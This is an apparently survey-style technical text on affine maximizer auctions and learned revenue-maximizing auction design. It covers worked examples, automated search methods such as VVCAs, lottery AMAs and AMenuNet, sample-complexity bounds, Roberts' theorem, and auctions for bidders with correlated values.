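An affine maximizer auction with one item, two bidders of weight 1, and a boost of 0.5 for leaving the item unsold is a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, which is Myerson's optimal auction for values uniform on $[0,1]$. If the bids are 0.8 and 0.3, the three outcomes score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the first bidder wins. Without that bidder, the best score would be 0.5, for keeping the item, so the winner pays 0.5. If the second bid is 0.6 instead, the winner pays 0.6. If both bids are below 0.5, the item stays unsold and nobody pays.

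More generally, an AMA can reproduce Myerson's auction whenever each virtual value is a rising straight line, $\varphi_i(v) = a_i v + c_i$. The seller uses $a_i$ as bidder $i$'s weight and $c_i$ as the boost for selling to that bidder. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on $[0,1]$, and bidder 2's value has the distribution of the lower of two such draws. Their virtual values are then $2v - 1$ and $1.5v - 0.5$. Bids of 0.8 and 0.75 give virtual values of 0.6 and 0.625, so bidder 2 wins with the lower bid and pays $(0.6 + 0.5)/1.5 \approx 0.733$.

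With two items, a boost can raise payments without changing who gets what. Suppose bidder 1 bids 0.9 and 0.2 for the two items, bidder 2 bids 0.3 and 0.7, and both weights are 1. The table gives the scores of the four ways to sell both items, first in the VCG auction and then with a boost of 0.3 for each allocation that gives both items to one bidder. The last two columns give the boosted scores, each omitting a different bidder's term.

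| Candidate | No boost | With boost | Without bidder 1 | Without bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 to bidder 1, item 2 to bidder 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item 2 to bidder 1, item 1 to bidder 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both to bidder 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Both to bidder 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

In the VCG auction, each bidder pays the rival's bid for what they win. Bidder 1 pays $1.0 - 0.7 = 0.3$ and bidder 2 pays $1.1 - 0.9 = 0.2$, for a revenue of 0.5. With the boost, the same allocation wins, but the alternatives that determine the payments score 0.3 more. Bidder 1 now pays $1.3 - 0.7 = 0.6$ and bidder 2 pays $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$, so revenue rises to 1.1.

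The optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found for values on $[c, c+1]$ also uses boosts. It splits the items only when each bidder leads on a different item by more than 1/3, which amounts to a boost of 1/3 for giving both items to one bidder. Its reserve price on the pair amounts to a boost for the seller keeping both items.

A boost can also be too large. In the example, a boost of $\lambda$ earns $0.5 + 2\lambda$ as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.5, so revenue approaches 1.5. Just past 0.5, the auction gives both items to bidder 1, who pays 1.0. Bidder 2 pays nothing, and revenue falls by a third. Every sampled value profile has sudden drops in revenue like this one, at different values of the parameters, and training has to find parameters that do well on average.

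### Searching over weights and boosts

Likhodedov and Sandholm turned this into a method of automated design in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004). They searched the weights and boosts by hill climbing, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to increase revenue and stops when small changes no longer help. They also started the practice of designing auctions from sampled values instead of a full description of the distribution. *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) covers searches in the full space of AMAs and in a smaller family.

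The smaller family is a response to the number of boosts. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, each item can go to any bidder or to nobody, which makes $(n+1)^m$ deterministic allocations. For three bidders and ten items there are already 1,048,576. Likhodedov and Sandholm's *virtual valuations combinatorial auctions* (VVCAs) build the boost of an allocation from separate boosts for each bidder's bundle:

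$$\lambda(A) = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i(A_i).$$

An auction with three bidders and ten items then needs only $3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$ boosts. The name comes from how the parameters rescale and shift each bidder's value for each bundle before the VCG rule applies.

*Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2016) arranges these and other restricted AMAs in a hierarchy. A *λ-auction* allows any boosts but gives all bidders the same weight. A *mixed bundling auction* allows a boost only for allocations that give all items to one bidder, as in the two-item example, and another version adds reserve prices.

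### Learning the allocations as well

All of these searches considered only deterministic allocations. In 2022, Curry and colleagues allowed lotteries over allocations and made the candidate allocations learnable parameters. Their *lottery AMA* starts with 2,048 or 4,096 random allocations, and training adjusts the probabilities in each one along with the boosts. The method could also learn the bidder weights, but they fixed these at 1 because all their test distributions treated the bidders alike.

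The parameters must describe valid allocations throughout training, so for each item in each candidate allocation, the method uses one unrestricted number per bidder and one for a dummy bidder, who represents the item going unsold. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Without the dummy's share, the bidders' probabilities add up to at most 1, so no candidate allocates an item more than once.

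Training uses a soft approximation of the rule that picks the winning candidate, as in RochetNet, and the finished auction uses the exact rule. Each run took 9,000 steps with 32,768 new value profiles per step, about 295 million in all.

Curry and colleagues chose a distribution on which lotteries should help, to test whether they do. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) proves that when unit-demand bidders each buy a single option and there are more than four types of item, the best lotteries can earn arbitrarily many times as much revenue as the best item prices. Curry and colleagues adapted the construction in that proof to four items, five possible value vectors and two unit-demand bidders who draw their values independently.

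Over eight random starts, the lottery AMA earned 2.06 on average, while an AMA restricted to deterministic allocations earned 0.842. The worst lottery run (1.87) beat the best deterministic run (1.462).

The ratio of the two averages probably overstates how much lotteries increase revenue here. The deterministic runs all had the same 20 allocations available and differed only in their starting boosts, yet their revenues ranged from 0.627 to 1.462. Most of them evidently stopped far from the best deterministic AMA. Comparing the best run of each kind still gives lotteries a large advantage, about 48%. However, the distribution was chosen to favour lotteries. On the standard test with two additive bidders and two uniform items, the same method could have used lotteries but produced only deterministic allocations.

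### Why most of the candidates disappear

After training, Curry and colleagues ran each auction on 100,000 value profiles and counted the candidates that it chose at least once.

| Auction | Candidates before training | Candidates in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 unit-demand bidders, 4 items, distribution favouring lotteries | 2,048 | 8–15 |
| 2 additive bidders, 2 uniform items | 4,096 | 7–10 |
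| 3 additive bidders, 10 uniform items | 4,096 | 58–64 |

This makes the trained auction easy to interpret. A seller can publish the remaining allocations, their boosts and the bidders' weights, and a bidder can work out the outcome of any auction with simple arithmetic. Curry and colleagues contrast this with RegretNet and its relatives, whose only full description is the network's parameters. The published list shows what the auction can do, though it doesn't explain why a particular boost is 0.3 rather than 0.4.

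Curry and colleagues tested whether they could save effort by starting with only ten allocations. They first took the allocations that survived training in a large menu, reset them to their original random values, and trained them again without the others. They also trained menus of the same size from new random values. In the auction with two uniform items, the reset menus earned 0.870 on average, as much as the full-sized ones, while the menus with new values earned 0.772. On the distribution that favours lotteries, the averages were 1.836 and 1.197, and the reset menus did not fully match the full-sized ones.

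So the starting values matter a great deal, and a large menu helps because it contains many of them. This resembles the *lottery ticket hypothesis* of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, which holds that large neural networks train well because they contain small parts that happen to start in a good place. (The name is unrelated to lottery allocations.) As further evidence, when Curry and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting values with different sampled bidders, largely the same candidates survived. The overlap between the sets of survivors (shared candidates divided by all candidates in either set) was between 0.64 and 0.82.

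Hertrich and colleagues offer a geometric reason why spare candidates help. Their result for RochetNet menus that rely on about $\sqrt{K}$ of their $K$ options extends to AMAs in which all weights are 1. A path of five straight pieces connects two such AMAs, again without a revenue loss of more than a small $\varepsilon$, if both meet a stricter condition. With probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/n$, the $\sqrt{K}$ candidates must include the winning allocation and the allocations that would win if any one bidder were absent. Here $n$ is the number of bidders, each of whom values all the items together at no more than 1.

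The square root of 4,096 candidates is 64. The counts for two items are well below that limit, and the count for ten items is barely within it. It is unclear whether all of these auctions meet the full condition, because Curry and colleagues counted only the allocations chosen on test profiles, while the condition also includes the runners-up that determine payments.

A second theorem needs no such condition and holds for every distribution, but it requires at least

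$$\left(\frac{16\,n^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{2nm}$$

candidates. For two bidders, two items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $7 \times 10^{32}$, so only the first theorem has any bearing on real training runs.

The proof for several bidders is harder because of the boosts. With all weights equal to 1, revenue is

$$\sum_i W_{-i} - (n-1)\,W - \lambda(A^*),$$

where $W$ is the winning score. The first two terms change little when the candidates change slightly, but the last can jump if a different candidate wins. Hertrich and colleagues deal with this by shrinking all boosts slightly in proportion, which tilts close decisions towards candidates with small boosts.

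As with RochetNet, these paths help explain why gradient training succeeds but don't guarantee that it will. Hertrich and colleagues advise enlarging the menu and training again if the results are poor, but this has limits. With five bidders and ten uniform items, Curry and colleagues tried several times and failed to beat running Myerson's auction separately for each item.

### Producing the menu with a transformer

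In the lottery AMA, each candidate is a separate block of numbers, and nothing learned about one candidate carries over to another. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMenuNet, which instead computes all candidates, boosts and weights with a single neural network trained by gradient descent.

The network takes a short vector for each bidder and each item. Depending on the auction, this vector holds public information, such as an advertiser's line of business, or only encodes an identity number. The network forms a grid of all bidder–item pairs, again with a dummy bidder for unsold items. A transformer then relates the entries within each row and each column of the grid. The network outputs the chosen number of candidate allocations, up to 1,024 in these experiments, along with a boost for each candidate and a weight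 for each bidder.

The network does not take the bids as input. Only the ordinary AMA rule uses them, after the network has run, to pick a candidate and set the payments. The auction therefore stays truthful however complicated the network is.

In one test, three bidders compete for one item, and their values follow an exponential distribution with mean 3. The virtual value is $v - 3$, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 3, which earns 2.749. AMenuNet earned 2.738 and the lottery AMA 2.724. An AMA can express the best auction, so these small shortfalls come from the approximations in training rather than from the limits of the AMA family.

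Duan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. In one auction with five bidders and two items, where a bidder who valued one item highly tended to value the other less, the complete method earned revenue of 0.755. Revenue fell to 0.701 with all weights fixed at 1, to 0.696 with a plain network in place of the transformer, and to 0.336 with all boosts set to zero. Using all deterministic allocations instead of learned ones reduced revenue only slightly, to 0.747, but larger auctions have too many such allocations to list.

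The learned menus often contain lotteries. In auctions where values depended on public information, the share of randomised allocations rose from about 1% with two bidders and two items to 54% with three bidders and ten items. With uniform values, however, the ten allocations that mattered most were deterministic in every case that Duan and colleagues show. For two bidders and five items, one of these was the empty allocation with a large boost, so the network had learned to set a reserve price, as in the one-item example.

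The network applies the same rules to all bidders and all items, so it can design auctions of sizes not used in training. A network trained on two bidders and five items earned 2.203 with ten items, slightly more than separate Myerson auctions (2.140) but less than a network trained for ten items (about 2.39). It did badly with two items, earning 0.121 compared with 0.427 for the separate auctions.

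### Keeping all the deterministic allocations

AMenuNet still needs a menu of limited size, which becomes its main weakness in large auctions. With 30 bidders and five items, there are $31^5$ deterministic allocations, more than 28 million. Duan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition*, tested an auction of this size in which bidder $i$'s values were uniform on $[0, i]$. AMenuNet earned 88.2 and the lottery AMA 74.1. The VCG auction, which needs no training, earned 105.4 because it can give each item to the bidder who values it most.

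Their own method, which appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, earned 108.3. It returns to VVCAs and starts training from the VCG auction. Every deterministic allocation remains available, and the method never has to list them all. A VVCA's score is a sum of separate terms for the bidders, so it is possible to build the best allocation one bidder at a time. Let $M(i, S)$ be the highest total score from dividing the set of items $S$ among the first $i$ bidders. Then

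$$M(i, S) = \max_{B \subseteq S} \left[\, M(i-1,\, S \setminus B) + w_i v_i(B) + \lambda_i(B) \right].$$

The number of steps grows as $n\,3^m$, because each item is either in $B$, in $S$ but not in $B$, or outside $S$. For five bidders and ten items, that is about 295,000 steps, compared with 60 million allocations. This growth is still exponential in the number of items, and probably no method avoids that in general, because finding the winning allocation of a VVCA is NP-hard.

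The second part of the method deals with the cliffs in revenue. An honest bidder's utility in an AMA is $(W - W_{-i})/w_i$, so revenue is the total value of the allocated items minus what the bidders keep:

$$R = \sum_i v_i(A^*) \;-\; \sum_i \frac{W - W_{-i}}{w_i}.$$

The second sum changes continuously with the parameters and has an ordinary gradient. The first is constant until the winning allocation changes, and then it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't reflect the jumps. According to Duan and colleagues, the earlier searches over VVCAs left out the first sum's effect because they computed the direction of improvement with the winning allocation held fixed.

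The new method estimates the missing part by trying small random changes. If $Z(\theta)$ is the total value of the allocated items under parameters $\theta$, it draws $r$ random directions $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_r$ from a normal distribution and computes

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{Z(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_k) - Z(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\epsilon_k .$$

In expectation, this is the gradient of a smoothed version of $Z$. The experiments used 8 to 32 directions and $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.01.

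In the two-item example, suppose the boost has reached 0.495. The continuous part of revenue has a slope of $+2$, so a method that follows only this slope keeps raising the boost past 0.5, where the total value of the allocated items drops from 1.6 to 1.1. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed value has a slope of about $-17.6$ at 0.495, so following the combined gradient correctly lowers the boost.

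In practice this matters mainly when the bidders differ. With five bidders, ten items and bidder $i$'s values uniform on $[0, i]$, the full method earned 24.4, compared with 23.1 without the smoothed part and 22.4 for the older search. Revenue for both simpler versions fell noticeably during training. When all the bidders had the same distribution, the three versions earned nearly identical revenue.

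VVCAs are a smaller family than AMAs, and these VVCAs offer no lotteries, yet they earn more in large auctions. So the search and the length of the menu limited the revenue of the randomised methods there, not the expressiveness of AMAs. In the same experiments, the lottery AMA or AMenuNet earned more only in three small auctions with two bidders. The VVCA method can also handle bidders who value a bundle at more or less than the sum of its items, which the two randomised methods, as designed, cannot.

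Some applications avoid the problem because they have few possible outcomes. *DiffAuction* (2026) uses a learned AMA to sell advertising inside generated images. All advertisers share one image, so the auction chooses a single configuration from a fixed list. Each configuration sets a target share for every advertiser. Training adjusts only the advertisers' weights and the configurations' boosts.

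### How many sampled bidders are enough

A seller with only a limited sample of past values also risks overfitting. The parameters that maximize revenue on the sample may bring in much less from new bidders, and a family with more parameters has more ways to fit noise in the data.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik asked how large a sample must be so that, with high probability, every auction in a family has an average revenue on the sample within $\varepsilon$ of its expected revenue. Such a guarantee covers whatever auction a training method returns, even if the search stopped too early. The usual tools of learning theory don't apply directly, because they assume that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the result, whereas revenue can jump. Their second paper, *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization* (2017), relies instead on the fact that,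 for any fixed set of bids, revenue is piecewise linear in the parameters. The number of samples needed depends on how finely the boundaries between the pieces divide the parameter space.

Let $U$ be the highest possible revenue. The second paper's bounds give a sufficient sample size of $(U/\varepsilon)^2$ times a factor that depends on the family. The table leaves out constants, so its last column gives only orders of magnitude.

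| Family | Boosts for 3 bidders and 10 items | Factor | Factor for 3 bidders and 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAs with all deterministic allocations | 1,048,576 | $n^{m+1}\, m \log n$ | 2,000,000 |
| VVCAs | 3,072 | $n^2\, m\, 2^m \log n$ | 100,000 |
| Mixed bundling auctions with reserve prices | 1, plus reserve prices | $m(\log n + m)$ | 100 |

If values lie between 0 and 1, revenue from ten items is at most 10. Estimating revenue to within 0.1 then multiplies each factor by 10,000, which gives about 20 billion profiles for the full AMA family and about a million for mixed bundling with reserves. The training runs described above used a few hundred million.

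These figures are worst cases over all distributions and all auctions in a family, so a particular auction may need far fewer samples. In their first paper, Balcan and colleagues proved that any guarantee of this type needs on the order of at least $n^m$ samples for λ-auctions and $2^m$ for VVCAs, so the exponential growth is unavoidable for such guarantees. For mixed bundling auctions without reserve prices, they found a sufficient number of samples that does not depend on the number of bidders or items, except through $U$.

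With little data, a seller may therefore do better with a simple family than with a rich one that contains a better auction. To balance the two effects, Balcan and colleagues propose that the seller find the best auction at each level of a hierarchy of families, subtract an allowance for that level's possible error from the auction's revenue on the sample, and pick the auction with the highest result.

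## Truthful auctions that affine maximizers cannot represent

Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, affine maximizers are the only truthful rules. Auctions do not meet those conditions, and some truthful auctions outside the family exist that earn more revenue.

### Roberts' theorem

Suppose a group has to choose one outcome from a list, and member $i$ gives outcome $a$ the value $v_i(a)$. A choice rule $f$ turns the reported values into an outcome. Call the rule *implementable* if some system of payments makes honesty best for every member, whatever the others report. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives a formal version of the theorem. It assumes that

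- the list has at least three outcomes,
- the rule chooses each of them for some combination of reports,
- a member's values for the outcomes can be any real numbers, in any combination.

*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) also lists the condition that the rule is deterministic, so it involves no lotteries. Every implementable rule then has the form

$$f(v) \in \arg\max_a \left[\, C_a + \sum_i k_i\, v_i(a) \right],$$

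with fixed weights $k_i \ge 0$, not all zero, and fixed constants $C_a$. These are the weights and boosts of an affine maximizer.

The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. Majority voting between two options is truthful without payments, but it isn't an affine maximizer because its result doesn't depend on how much each voter cares.

The theorem restricts the choice of outcome but leaves some freedom in the payments. The designer can add to bidder $i$'s payment any amount that depends only on the others' reports, because $i$ can't influence it. The AMA payment formula sets this amount using $W_{-i}$, the best score without bidder $i$, which ensures that no honest bidder makes a loss.

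### Why auctions have more truthful rules

An auction of one item between two bidders has three outcomes, and the rule can use all of them. But bidder 1's value is always $v_1$ if bidder 1 wins and zero otherwise. Roberts' theorem requires each bidder's values to vary freely across outcomes, so it must also allow for bidders who would pay to keep the item from a rival or to have a rival win it. With two bidders and two items there are nine outcomes, so each bidder would need nine freely varying values, whereas two numbers describe an additive bidder. Auction theory also usually restricts values by assuming that extra items never reduce a bundle's value.

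These restrictions enlarge the set of truthful rules because they remove some of the inequalities that a truthful rule must satisfy. There is one inequality for each pair of a true value and a possible lie, so values that can't occur no longer add any.

For example, let bidder 1 win the item if $b_1 > b_2^2$ and bidder 2 win otherwise. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $b_2^2$ for bidder 1 and $\sqrt{b_1}$ for bidder 2, so neither can gain by lying. A deterministic AMA compares $w_1 b_1 + \lambda_1$ with $w_2 b_2 + \lambda_2$, so the boundary between the bids where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins is a straight line. The boundary in this auction is the curve $b_1 = b_2^2$, so no deterministic AMA can represent it.

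Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, gave a new proof of the theorem that they hoped would help extend it to auctions. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003) had already proved a partial extension in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*. They added a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that if new bids move the outcome from $a$ to $b$, the difference between some bidder's values for $a$ and $b$ must have changed. A truthful combinatorial auction that meets this condition must be "almost" an affine maximizer, meaning that it must choose like one when bidders' values are large enough but can choose differently when they are low.

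When there are two bidders and the auction must allocate every item, every truthful auction is almost an affine maximizer, even without the extra condition. But a seller can often raise more revenue by setting reserve prices and sometimes keeping items, and this result does not cover such auctions.

Sun and colleagues cite the 2003 result of Lavi and colleagues as showing that AMAs are "approximately universal" under certain distributions. This overstates the result, because its conditions concern the auction's rule rather than the distribution of values, and a revenue-maximising auction may violate them.

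### Two bidders with opposed values

Bidders' values often depend on a common cause. *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions* (Huo, Zheng and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a winter clothing merchant and a beach volleyball merchant who bid for the same advertising slot. As the seasons change, one merchant's value rises while the other's falls.

Sun and colleagues study an extreme version. One item is for sale, $v_1$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and $v_2 = 1 - v_1$. A seller who knows this can infer each bidder's value from the other's bid. Let bidder 1 buy the item at the price

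$$\max\{\,b_2,\; 1 - b_2\,\},$$

and offer bidder 2 the same terms with the roles reversed. Neither price depends on the buyer's own bid, so the auction is truthful, and nobody has to buy at a loss. The $b_2$ in the formula keeps both bidders from buying the item at once, apart from ties. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, bidder 1 faces a price of 0.8 and pays its full value. (The buyer is indifferent, so a real seller might take off a cent.) Average revenue is

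$$\int_0^1 \max\{v,\, 1-v\}\, dv = \tfrac34 ,$$

which is all the value there is to collect.

This auction violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With bids of 0.6 and 0.3, bidder 1 faces a price of 0.7 and the item stays unsold. If bidder 2's bid rises to 0.5, bidder 1's price falls to 0.5 and bidder 1 buys. The outcome changes from "unsold" to "bidder 1 wins" even though neither bidder's value for either outcome has changed.

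In a deterministic AMA, bidder 1 pays the following when it wins:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\max\{\,w_2 v_2 + \lambda_2,\; \lambda_0,\; \lambda_1\} - \lambda_1\Big],$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the boost for keeping the item. The rival's value appears only once, inside a maximum and with a positive weight, so the payment can't fall as $v_2$ rises. In the optimal auction it has to fall. Bidder 1 should pay 0.8 when the rival's value is 0.2 and only 0.6 when it is 0.4.

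A deterministic AMA that treats both bidders alike is a second-price auction with a reserve price $r$. If $r \le 1/2$, the item always sells, and the winner pays the larger of $r$ and the lower value. The lower value is uniform on $[0, 1/2]$, so revenue is

$$2r \cdot r + \int_r^{1/2} 2x\, dx = \tfrac14 + r^2 .$$

If $r > 1/2$, the item sells with probability $2(1-r)$ at price $r$, for a revenue of $2r(1-r)$. Both revenue expressions peak at 1/2 when $r = 1/2$, so the seller gets two thirds of the optimum.

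Unequal weights and boosts don't raise this limit. Because $v_2$ falls as $v_1$ rises, bidder 1 wins exactly when $v_1$ is above some threshold $t$. Bidder 1 pays at most $t$ at the threshold, and no more than that at higher values of $v_1$, because $v_2$ is lower there. The seller therefore collects at most $t(1-t) \le 1/4$ from bidder 1, and by the same argument at most 1/4 from bidder 2.

Lotteries help, as in an AMA with equal weights and boosts of 0.75 for keeping the item, 0 for selling it to either bidder, and 0.25 for a coin toss between them. If ties lead to a sale, a bidder with a value above 0.75 wins outright and pays 0.75. Otherwise a coin toss allocates the item, and each bidder pays half its value, for a total of 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so this AMA earns 5/8. In the coin-toss case, bidder 1 pays $1/2 - v_2/2$, which falls as bidder 2's value rises. The restriction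 to rising payments applies only when the rivals receive nothing, although Sun and colleagues describe rising payments as a general feature of AMAs.

The direction of the correlation matters too. If the two values were always equal, an ordinary second-price auction would charge the winner its full value.

### How large the loss can be

Sun and colleagues proved that with correlated values, the best deterministic AMA can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue, even with one item. Bidder 1's value in their construction lies between a small number $\epsilon$ and 1, with density proportional to $1/v^2$. This distribution makes every fixed price earn about the same small amount. The other bidders have still smaller values, which fall as bidder 1's value rises and so reveal it exactly. A seller who uses this information collects bidder 1's full value, on average

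$$\frac{\epsilon \ln(1/\epsilon)}{1-\epsilon}.$$

By the same threshold argument as above, a deterministic AMA can't earn more from bidder 1 than a fixed price would. Its revenue is at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, plus a negligible amount from the other bidders. The ratio of its revenue to the benchmark is $1/\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which shrinks very slowly. It reaches 10% when $\epsilon$ is about 1/22,000, and 1% when $\epsilon$ is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The theorem rules out any general guarantee for deterministic AMAs, but losses of that size require very strange distributions.

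The result is weaker for AMAs with lotteries. An AMA with any finite list of candidates earns strictly less than the optimum on this distribution, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how much less. The proof relies on the allocation changing only finitely many times as bidder 1's value rises, while the optimal payment rises continuously.

### A fee that depends on the rivals' bids

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that when bidders' values are correlated, a truthful auction can, under certain conditions, collect the bidders' full value in expectation. But the bidders break even only on average and may lose money in a particular auction. Huo and colleagues consider this impractical because a bidder could run out of money.

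The *correlation-aware AMA* (CA-AMA) of Sun and colleagues uses the freedom that Roberts' theorem leaves in the payments. It keeps the AMA's allocation rule and charges

$$p_i = p_i^{\text{AMA}} + p_i^{\text{Cor}}(b_{-i}),$$

where a neural network computes the extra fee from the other bidders' bids. Bidder $i$ can't change its own fee, so the auction stays exactly truthful for any setting of the network.

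In the example with $v_2 = 1 - v_1$, the seller can run a second-price auction and also charge each bidder a fee of $\max\{0,\, 1 - 2b\}$, where $b$ is the other bidder's bid. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, bidder 1 pays 0.2 for the item and a fee of 0.6, which add up to its full value, and bidder 2 pays nothing. Expected revenue is 3/4.

The difficulty is individual rationality, because a bidder owes the fee whether or not it wins. If bidder 1's value were 0.5 instead of 0.8, it would still pay 0.8 in total and lose 0.3. That combination never occurs under the assumed distribution, and Sun and colleagues require only that honest bidders avoid losses at combinations that can occur. The highest fee that meets this requirement is

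$$\min_{v_i}\; u_i^{\text{AMA}}(v_i, v_{-i}),$$

the smallest utility the AMA leaves bidder $i$, taken over all the values $v_i$ that can occur together with $v_{-i}$.

If bidder $i$'s items might be worth nothing to it whatever the other bidders' values are, the minimum in the formula is zero, and so is the fee. This happens in the standard tests with independent values uniform on $[0,1]$. Sun and colleagues proved more generally that for one item and independent values, fees do not improve on the best deterministic AMA. They conjecture that the same holds for several items.

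During training, the program can't enforce individual rationality exactly, so it adds a penalty. The objective is the negative of revenue plus a multiple $\gamma$ of

$$\sum_i \max\{0,\, -u_i\},$$

the total loss of the honest bidders. The program raises $\gamma$ when the average loss exceeds a target of 0.001 and lowers it when the loss is smaller. This resembles the penalty on misreporting in characterisation-free methods but is much cheaper to compute. Each sampled profile already reveals the bidders' losses, so no search for profitable lies is necessary. After training the AMA and the fees together, the program freezes the AMA and adjusts the fees alone, using the exact allocation rule instead of its softmax approximation. With five bidders and five items, training took 1 hour 55 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for AMenuNet.

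### Revenue with correlated bidders

In the main experiments, each item has a total value uniform on $[0.5, 1]$, split among the bidders in random proportions that depend on a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, one bidder usually holds most of an item's value, so the bidders' values are strongly opposed. The shares are more even at $\alpha = 2$. The table shows average revenue, the bidders' average loss and the share of test profiles with a loss for six of the eight auctions of this kind.

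| Auction | AMenuNet | CA-AMA | Average loss | Profiles with a loss | CA-AMA with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$, 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.0011 | 2.0% | 0.826 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.881 | 2.366 | 0.0048 | 3.9% | 2.269 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, 3 bidders, 10 items | 3.136 | 3.621 | 0.0031 | 1.2% | 3.562 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, 5 bidders, 5 items | 1.212 | 1.321 | 0.0009 | 0.5% | 1.308 |
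| $\alpha = 2$, 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.736 | 1.944 | 0.0028 | 2.4% | 1.893 |
| $\alpha = 2$, 5 bidders, 5 items | 1.024 | 1.041 | 0.0005 | 0.8% | 1.033 |

The average loss sometimes ended up several times above the target of 0.001, though it stayed small compared with revenue.

The last column gives the revenue after a repair that makes the auction strictly individually rational. After the auction computes the outcome, any bidder who would make a loss receives nothing and pays nothing, while the other bidders keep their computed outcomes. Bidder $i$'s utility becomes $\max\{u_i, 0\}$. An honest bid maximises $u_i$, so it also maximises $\max\{u_i, 0\}$, and the auction remains truthful.

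The exit costs the seller much more than it saves the bidders. With two bidders, five items and $\alpha = 0.5$, it removes an average loss of 0.0048 but reduces revenue by about 0.097, twenty times as much, because a bidder who exits to avoid a small loss pays nothing and its items stay unsold.

Even so, the repaired CA-AMA earned between 1% and 21% more than AMenuNet in all eight auctions. The gains were larger when the values were more strongly opposed, as the theory suggests. Both still earned less than the items' full value. With two bidders, five items and $\alpha = 0.5$, the items are worth 3.07 on average to the bidders who value them most. AMenuNet collected 61% of that and the repaired CA-AMA 74%.

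Sun and colleagues also report gains of 12% and 22% in two auctions where the second bidder's value for an item is either one minus the first bidder's or independent of it. These gains are harder to interpret because the experiment may not have used the distribution as described. When the two values sum to one with probability 0.6, a VCG auction of five such items should earn about 1.42, but they report 1.70.

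The repaired auction still can't represent every truthful auction, because the price differences between bundles come from the AMA. The fee raises all the prices on a bidder's menu by the same amount, and the exit adds a free empty option. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the optimum for some distributions. They also left GemNet out of the comparison because it is complicated to implement for several bidders, so the experiments don't show how much more a more general truthful auction would have earned.

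Prices that depend on rivals' bids can also encourage collusion. Truthfulness only ensures that a bidder cannot gain by lying on its own. In the example with opposed values, suppose bidder 2 bids 0.4 instead of its true value of 0.2. It still loses and pays nothing, but bidder 1's price falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the two could share the saving.

### Scores that use every bid

For a single item, the *Conditional Auction Net* (CAN) of Huo and colleagues builds the correlation into the choice of winner. It extends MyersonNet, in which each bidder's score depends only on its own bid. In CAN, a bidder's score depends on all the bids:

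$$r_i(b) = \min_z \max_q \left( e^{\alpha^i_{zq}}\, b_i - \gamma^i_{zq} \cdot b_{-i} + \beta^i_{zq} \right), \qquad \gamma^i_{zq} \ge 0 .$$

The coefficients' signs mean that raising a bid increases the bidder's own score and never increases a rival's. The score $r_0$ for keeping the item has the same form but does not increase with any bid. As in MyersonNet, the highest score wins and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so the auction is exactly truthful for any parameters. It is also individually rational at every combination of values, without a penalty or a repair.

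CAN can represent the optimal auction for $v_2 = 1 - v_1$. Set $r_1 = b_1$, $r_2 = b_2$ and

$$r_0 = \max\{\,1 - b_1,\; 1 - b_2\,\}.$$

With bids of 0.8 and 0.2, bidder 1's score of 0.8 equals $r_0$. If bidder 1 bid any lower, the item would go unsold, so the price is 0.8. Every deterministic single-item AMA is a special case of CAN, with scores $w_i b_i + \lambda_i$ and a constant $r_0$. The constant $r_0$ limits these auctions because it gives each bidder a reserve price that does not depend on the rivals' bids.

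With two bidders, any deterministic truthful auction of one item can be described by two curves, each giving one bidder's lowest winning bid as a function of the other's bid. The curves cannot cross, because both bidders would then win at once. Huo and colleagues chose to learn scores because it is hard to keep two separately learned curves from crossing. The sign restrictions on the scores are sufficient for truthfulness but not necessary. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Valuation Distributions* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, claimed that these restrictions do not reduce expressiveness. The 2025 version says instead that CAN may be unable to express some truthful auctions, and that it is difficult to determine which.

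Sun and colleagues tested CAN on several items by running it separately for each one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it earned more than AMenuNet in all four auctions, with 1.969 against 1.881 for two bidders and five items. At $\alpha = 2$, it earned less in three of the four, with 1.673 against 1.736 for the same numbers of bidders and items. Selling items separately gives up the gains from bundling, which are larger than the gains from using the correlation when the correlation is weak. The repaired CA-AMA, which can use both, earned more than CAN in all eight auctions.

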